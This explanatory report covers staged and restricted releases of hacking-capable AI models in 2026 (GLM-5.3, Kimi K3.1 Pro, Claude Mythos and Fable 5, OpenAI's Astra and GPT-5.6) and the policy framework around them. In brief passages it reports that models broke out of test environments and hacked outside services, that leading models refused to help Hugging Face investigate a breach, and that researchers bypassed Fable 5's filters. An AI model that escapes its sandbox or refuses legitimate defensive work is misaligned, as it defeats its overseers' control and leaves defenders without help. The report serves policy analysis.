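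Other developers hold back models for what look like commercial reasons. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025, only as a hosted service. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Such a delay lasts until the model has lost most of its commercial value. It may also delay misuse, but only as a side effect.

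### Z.ai's two weeks

The clearest recent case of a delay for safety is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Paying customers could already use it through Z.ai's API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

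Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a test of turning these flaws into working attacks, Z.ai measured a score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version. The strongest American models scored 76% to 78%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended so large a jump.

The timetable is a reason to doubt how much the release depended on the tests. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and published the weights exactly two weeks later, on 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. A fixed delay gives partners time to find problems, and perhaps to repair software that the model can break into, but it also puts pressure on the developer to publish the weights regardless of what the partners find. OpenAI had left its release date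 open in 2025, which made it easier to wait for test results.

Z.ai added a licence condition that requires institutions with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The condition covers companies that could offer the model to very many people, but not a small group that downloads it to break into other people's computers. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people use or change the model after publication.

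Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still due. Releasing the smaller model first is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-2, but over two weeks instead of nine months.

Z.ai argued that defenders need open models, and it had a recent example. After a breach that involved OpenAI's models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, the previous version of Z.ai's model, because the leading American models had refused to help. Rowan Zellers had argued in 2019 that keeping generators private hurts the people who defend against them. His argument is even stronger here, because security teams often need text that a cautious hosted model will not write. But attackers need such text too, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would speed up attacks, though OpenAI also competes with those models for customers.

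### Kimi K3 and outside testers

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had published the weights of an even larger model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. According to Forkast, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published a preliminary assessment of the model four days earlier. Outsiders had therefore examined it before its weights were public, as staged release is meant to allow.

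K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each step towards a full attack. It did not complete the final step, making the target run the attacker's code, on any of the 41 tasks. TechInformed reports that the strongest models in the comparison, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not block its attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that its overall estimate for K3 was less certain than its estimates for other models because it was based on this benchmark alone.

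These results suggest that an open K3 helped attackers less than many people had feared. It is unclear whether a worse result would have stopped Moonshot, which had only four days to reconsider the release.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, on 23 October, Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this time it had changed the training. Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as its general training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company traced the skill to texts about security in the training data and to security tasks in the later phase where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

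Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained on everything. In its internal test, a model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the program itself and a short hint about a recently discovered flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
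| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of the two other models. The full training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, but the removal took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model still solves four tasks in five. The removal did little to make the open model harmless, but it put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model on this test, which it would otherwise have outscored.

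Moonshot's main concern was how its model's cyber capability ranked against that of other models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and said that K3.1 Pro remained behind them.

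Unlike a filter on a server, the removal of the skill still applies after somebody downloads the weights. An attacker could train the skill back in, but would need suitable tasks and enough computing power to train K3, which has about 3 trillion parameters and 1.5 terabytes of weights. Those requirements would stop most amateurs but probably not a government.

### Twelve days without a stated purpose

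People could use K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's servers from the first day, and the weights followed on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised them by that date without explaining the wait. Moonshot had finished the safety work it described, removing the data and measuring the effect, before the announcement. So there is no evidence that the delay served a safety purpose, though Moonshot may have run further tests without mentioning them.

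A commercial purpose is at least as likely. Until the weights are out, customers who want the model have to buy it from Moonshot. The company clearly cares about competition from other hosts, because K3's licence requires any business that sells models as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If the purpose was commercial, the 12 days would resemble the week that EleutherAI gave its donors.

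| Model | Available before the weights | Wait | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Hosted use | 7 days | Thanks to donors |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Hosted use | 12 days, until the leak | A planned stage |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Nothing | 25 days after OpenAI announced the delay | Safety tests |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Hosted use, partner tests | 14 days | Security tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Hosted use | 12 days | None given |

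Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. None of these waits was long enough for much of this research. Two weeks may be enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of software, because testers can automate the attempts.

Moonshot's rule about the frontier also acts as a delay, possibly a longer one than the 12 days. If an open model must stay behind closed models that have been public for three months, its hacking skills should become public at least three months after a closed model's did. That gives the developers of closed models time to see how people misuse such skills, and defenders time to repair their software. But the rule depends on what counts as public. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before they can use the models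 that are best at hacking. If Moonshot counts those models as public, the three months begin before most defenders have had access to anything comparable.

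## Why are models skilled at hacking given to selected users first?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public, with filters against hacking. Security workers who pass Anthropic's checks can now use versions with fewer filters. OpenAI and Google have also given security specialists access first, although Google opened its model to paying customers after 13 days.

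### The case for a head start

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attacker has to find such a mistake and write an exploit, which is the input or code that takes advantage of it. Defenders look for the same mistakes and often write an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. A model that does this well helps both sides, and both may send it the same request.

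It is also hard to build a strong general model that isn't good at hacking. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect models skilled at hacking to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare these models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now run them constantly on important open-source code. Similarly, a software company could have a model check every new program before selling it.

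The world still runs on old code full of undiscovered mistakes. If everybody gets the model on the same day, an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, but a defender has to write a patch and get people to install it. Giving defenders the model first is meant to make up for this delay.

Defenders probably need months of early access to fix most of the flaws a model finds, since a few weeks is only enough for the most urgent repairs. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a program's maintainers and publishing the details. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

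### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. For the first time, the company had delayed internal use for a 24-hour review, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic writes in the model's system card, a report on its tests, that it chose a limited release because of the hacking skills it then observed.

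In the clearest comparison, the models tried to turn known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the results on five levels. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

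Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a computer and had a working exploit the next morning. This was worrying because it suggested that people with few skills could soon do what only experts had done before.

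Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws.

This evidence is better than what OpenAI had in 2019, because anyone with the targeted program can run an exploit and see whether it works, while it is a matter of judgement whether a fake article would mislead the public. Anthropic could not publish most of its exploits without helping attackers, so it published hashes of some of them instead. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. Once Anthropic releases the document, outsiders can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had the exploit when it published the hash, but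 until then they have to trust the company.

Some outsiders could test the model itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model outperformed earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen tests of hacking ability and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

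Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects the doubts of other specialists. One noted that the Firefox attack worked only with certain common security features switched off. That is a fair objection, but Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that combined four flaws to get past a browser's protections. The head of Hugging Face reported that small open-weight models, when given the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, "recovered much of the same analysis". Analysing a flaw that somebody has already located is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, but the result does suggest that attackers with cheap models already had part of the skill Anthropic was holding back.

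Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview speaks well of its judgement in April, but its own rules would have allowed it to release the model to everyone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company deals with catastrophic risks, and under that policy it judged the model's risks to be low. The system card states that the decision to limit the release did not come from the policy.

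### Who got Mythos Preview, and what Anthropic promised

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners. Most are very large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase, but one is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

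The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to let all its customers use models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. It also promised to report on the project within 90 days.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were joining the project, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations warning that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. Finding flaws faster helps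 little if nobody has time to fix them, and a longer list of unrepaired flaws gives attackers more reason to steal it.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and called the safeguards "robust enough".

The two posts are hard to reconcile, but the precision of the safeguards may explain part of the difference. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct legitimate work. For Fable 5 it accepted imprecise ones. For example, it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, and admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had moved from a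 model for a handful of organisations to a public version, in less than three months.

### One model with two sets of rules

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day, are the same underlying model. The difference lies in the filters around it. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told so. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, it switched off the hacking filters and limited access to its Glasswing partners, with a version for selected biologists to follow. (A US government order soon took both models offline, and Anthropic restored them in July.)

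The public version is therefore safe only as long as the filters work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on any request, and found none. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them. It also began keeping a 30-day record of all use of these models, which helps it notice attacks spread over many requests.

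In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers don't talk to the model directly, and they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model themselves, so the company can share the model's results much more widely than its full abilities.

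Later versions keep the same division. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the latest public version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme people apply to if they want to use Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 directly. The programme has had three levels since 6 October.

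| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

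The US government helps review applications for the highest level. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and other plainly harmful uses, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Anthropic kept to what it had said in April and never released Mythos Preview itself to the public. For the class of models as a whole, this was a staged release in the strict sense, because the company planned from the start to widen access and studied the risks between stages. The last stage differs from GPT-2's because Anthropic keeps the weights and ordinary customers still cannot use the hacking skills that led to the restriction. Access to those skills now depends on who the user is and what the work is for, so time alone will not widen it.

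### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Soon after Anthropic's announcement in April, OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. In *AI #164*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described it as a less capable model released in a similar way to Mythos.

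Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity specialists. On 10 November it opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

The evidence that Google did this for safety is circumstantial. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities, and the first users were people who defend computer systems. Google may have wanted to give these defenders a head start, or it may have wanted expert customers to try a security product before it went on general sale. Neither fact shows that Google considered the model too dangerous for everyone else.

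If Google did intend a head start, it lasted only thirteen days, about a tenth of the time that Anthropic's rules allow for repairing a flaw and publishing the details. It is also unclear how much the specialists gained. *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can’t Use It* (Park, 2026) cites Ars Technica's view that Carbon was only a slightly improved version of Google's previous model, Argon.

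### When the danger starts before release

OpenAI went further in August 2026 and slowed the development of a model, Astra. It had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own safety rules. In July, other OpenAI models, not including Astra, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously slowed work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

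On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI isolated risky experiments more thoroughly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It has since released models under the Astra name, so the pause was an expensive delay.

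A selected-user preview would not have prevented the July incident, because no outside user was involved. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 assumed that a model was harmless as long as it stayed in the lab, which is no longer a safe assumption for models that can hack. An early version of Mythos Preview also escaped from a closed test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Choosing the first users carefully protects against misuse by people, but a developer needs other measures against what a model may do during training and testing.

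### How the Mythos release compares with GPT-2's

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, links the two cases, but their procedures have less in common.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| What came in stages | Larger versions, each open to all | Larger groups of users |
| Who studied the risks | OpenAI and four research partners | Anthropic, its partners and a UK government institute |
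| What came before wider access | Little sign of misuse, similar models elsewhere | New filters, and checks on security users |
| What the public has at the end | The weights | Hosted use with hacking blocked |

Both developers judged for themselves when it was safe to go on. OpenAI was waiting mostly for information, while Anthropic was waiting until it had built something. Anthropic's condition for the next step was therefore clearer, although "robust enough" left it plenty of room for judgement.

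The partners' role also changed. Findings from OpenAI's partners were useful mainly for deciding about the next version of GPT-2, whereas Glasswing partners were supposed to repair their own software. If a rival had released an equally skilled model the next day, OpenAI's delay would have lost most of its value, but the repairs Glasswing partners had already made would have remained in place.

The length of the head start still depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Others published models comparable to GPT-2 within four to seven months. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Only four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was worried about its own model, Astra, though it initially kept Astra in-house. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, though it was weaker at writing exploits than the best American models,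 and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. So defenders probably had between four months and a year, depending on how good an attacker's model has to be to cause serious trouble.

Commentators immediately compared Mythos with GPT-2 but disagreed about what the comparison meant. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had acted on a general feeling of caution about a model that turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific, demonstrated danger. That distinction holds up well, but he was wrong to call Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that the public could not use at all at first, since Google had announced Meena and Imagen without giving the public any access. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

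The Decoder argued that after GPT-2 the industry dropped staged release and instead released models with safeguards. On this view, Mythos was a return to withholding because safeguards alone were no longer enough. But within nine weeks Anthropic was again releasing a model with safeguards. The preview gave Anthropic time to build them, so it looks more like an addition to the industry's usual method than a replacement for it.

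In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the quick release as proof that nothing had changed since 2019. He noted that some of the same people had worked on both announcements, described their method as "scare, hype, release", and suspected a sales motive. He also pointed out that the world had not ended in the two months since April. That is weak evidence, because only vetted organisations could use the model during that time, and a well-run restriction would also have prevented harm. His point about the speed is stronger, because a danger that no existing safeguard could handle in April was manageable by June, and outsiders could not check most of the work behind that change.

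### Large firms first

The first partners included several of the richest companies in the world. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked who benefits most when the best models go to a few companies that already dominate the industry. Axios reported in June that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors miss, and a small one that has to wait may lose customers for reasons unrelated to its skill.

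People who could not get GPT-2 could train their own model, as the Grover team and the Brown students did. A small security firm cannot train a model like Mythos, so it depends much more on the developer to give it access.

Anthropic had a reason for its choice of partners. It estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital has to wait for the maker of its operating system to fix flaws in it, so giving the maker the model first may protect the hospital better than giving the model to the hospital directly. This argument is strong for widely used software, but much weaker for organisations that run their own programs, or for those that install patches late, as small organisations with few technical staff often do.

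Anthropic has also widened access. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, in addition to the scanning service. Since October, independent researchers with a paid account and government ID have been able to apply for the Defense level.

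That was six months after Apple and Microsoft got access, and the levels still favour organisations. A lone researcher can use Mythos to confirm a flaw but cannot apply for the level that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. These rules probably keep out some capable people, but Anthropic has to judge strangers from documents, and a criminal can set up a company more easily than build a year of checkable work. The Grover team vetted applicants much less strictly in 2019, when a mistake would only have given someone a tool for writing fake news.

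## Has any agreement or government made staged release a requirement?

None of the main agreements that AI developers have made with each other or with governments requires staged release. The Partnership on AI recommends it for the most advanced models, and the European Union's code of practice lists it as one possible safeguard. The US government went further in June 2026, without a published rule. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks and got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Critics on the left and the right called this licensing.

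### What the Partnership on AI recommended

In March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held the dinner at which guests failed to agree on adding misuse checks to company reviews. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, including the paper, code, training data and trained model. One of the breakthroughs was a system that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. Anthropic faced a similar problem seven years later with Claude Mythos Preview.

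Twenty researchers then answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some were open to a review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, every organisation should follow the same rules instead of writing its own.

Leibowicz and colleagues came closest to staged release when they discussed timing. They reasoned that other labs would probably make the same advance soon, so a review could delay publication but hardly prevent it. They therefore suggested asking what defenders could do during the delay. They compared this with responsible disclosure in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it before telling the public. Nobody was required to act on these suggestions.

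In its later work on publication norms, the Partnership on AI advised researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals on how to publish in a way that "maximizes benefits while mitigating potential harms". That aim leaves open whether to publish in stages.

In its 2023 guidance on deploying large general-purpose models, the Partnership on AI recommended starting with "staged rollouts and restricted access" for frontier models before considering open availability. This is the clearest endorsement of staging in any of the texts discussed here, but the Partnership can't make anyone follow it, just as it could only advise Salesforce on CTRL in 2019.

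### Promises between 2022 and 2024

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint principles for deploying language models. Much of the advice only works for a developer that hosts its model. The companies recommended building systems to enforce usage rules, which might include "application approval prior to production access". Customers would then need approval before offering an application to the public, but the developer can still open the model to any number of customers on the first day because approval applies to each one separately.

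In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, and agreed that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". This did not require staged release, because a company could do all of it and then publish everything at once. The testing commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the commitments were made.

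President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it did not require staged release. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is stronger than a promise to stage a release, but it concerns whether to release a model, not how. Each company sets its own level. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, was one of the 16. It waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but it could have published them immediately without breaking the promise, provided it judged the risk acceptable.

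### The EU code and the companies' own frameworks

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The safety chapter lists "staging the access to the model" as an example safeguard, alongside filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse requests. The code's examples of staging cover most of the methods developers have tried since GPT-3: limiting API access to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights at first.

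Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do. Developers can meet this requirement with other safeguards instead of staged release. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model, so the Commission could perhaps impose something like a stage in a particular case.

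The companies' own safety frameworks mostly use thresholds. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the model reaches a threshold, the developer must have suitable safeguards before releasing it.

- Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 allowed the company to give "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 includes "trust-based access" among the possible safeguards against malicious users.
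- Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, a company body has to approve the safety case before a model with certain dangerous abilities reaches "general availability". This leaves room for a limited release first.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 has the instruction "do not release" for high-risk models, which stay with a core research team until Meta has reduced the risk.

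All four allow limited access, but none requires a developer to widen access in stages. A threshold is poorly suited to staged release because it makes release a yes-or-no decision after testing, and staging is most useful when the tests are inconclusive.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model that its own framework would have let it release more widely. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below the "Critical" level for hacking, but still announced a "phased release" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, partly because "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". This is a good reason to stage a release, and by giving it OpenAI admitted that its framework alone was not enough.

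| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2023 | Staged rollouts for frontier models at first | Recommendation |
| OpenAI, Cohere and AI21, 2022 | Enforcement of usage rules, perhaps by approving applications | Recommendation |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Tests before release, no stages | Voluntary promise |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No release above a risk level the company sets | Voluntary promise |
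| EU code, 2025 | Safeguards, with staged access as an example | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law |
| Company frameworks | Safeguards above certain thresholds | Company policy |

### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST, the US standards agency, examine major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials discussed stricter measures. Kevin Hassett, who headed the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security.

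The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders led to the cancellation. The main public objection was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, but some also worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The draft had given the government 90 days with a model. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks reduced this to 30 and kept the scheme voluntary, while another official pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

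Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

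The 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as press reports often said. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they may have the model to themselves. A developer could therefore complete all three steps without reaching the last stage of a staged release, which is release to the public.

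The scheme is formally voluntary, and one clause says it must not be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Just Security article that quotes Hassett praised the government's planned tests as a sound basis for reviewing models, but argued that the administration undermined the review by refusing to make it binding. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

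Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. The government intervened in two releases before then.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

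The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

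If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and withdrawing the models was out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others could also test the models it used in its comparison. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had found the filters extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic changed them. The government may also have worried more broadly that people would soon find worse bypasses, because this one was found within days.

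The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

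Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release. It described this partly as a continuation of existing work, but it announced the promise on the day the controls ended, so it probably did not feel entirely free to refuse.

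Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that required a transparent process and technical grounds. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for bypasses. The proposed scale scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it in a real attack, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. The government could reject the score, but it would have to explain itself if it acted against a bypass that everyone had agreed was minor.

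### GPT-5.6 and its 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Lutnick had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

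The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to have the power to approve or veto each customer. OpenAI itself wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending a list to waiting for permission.

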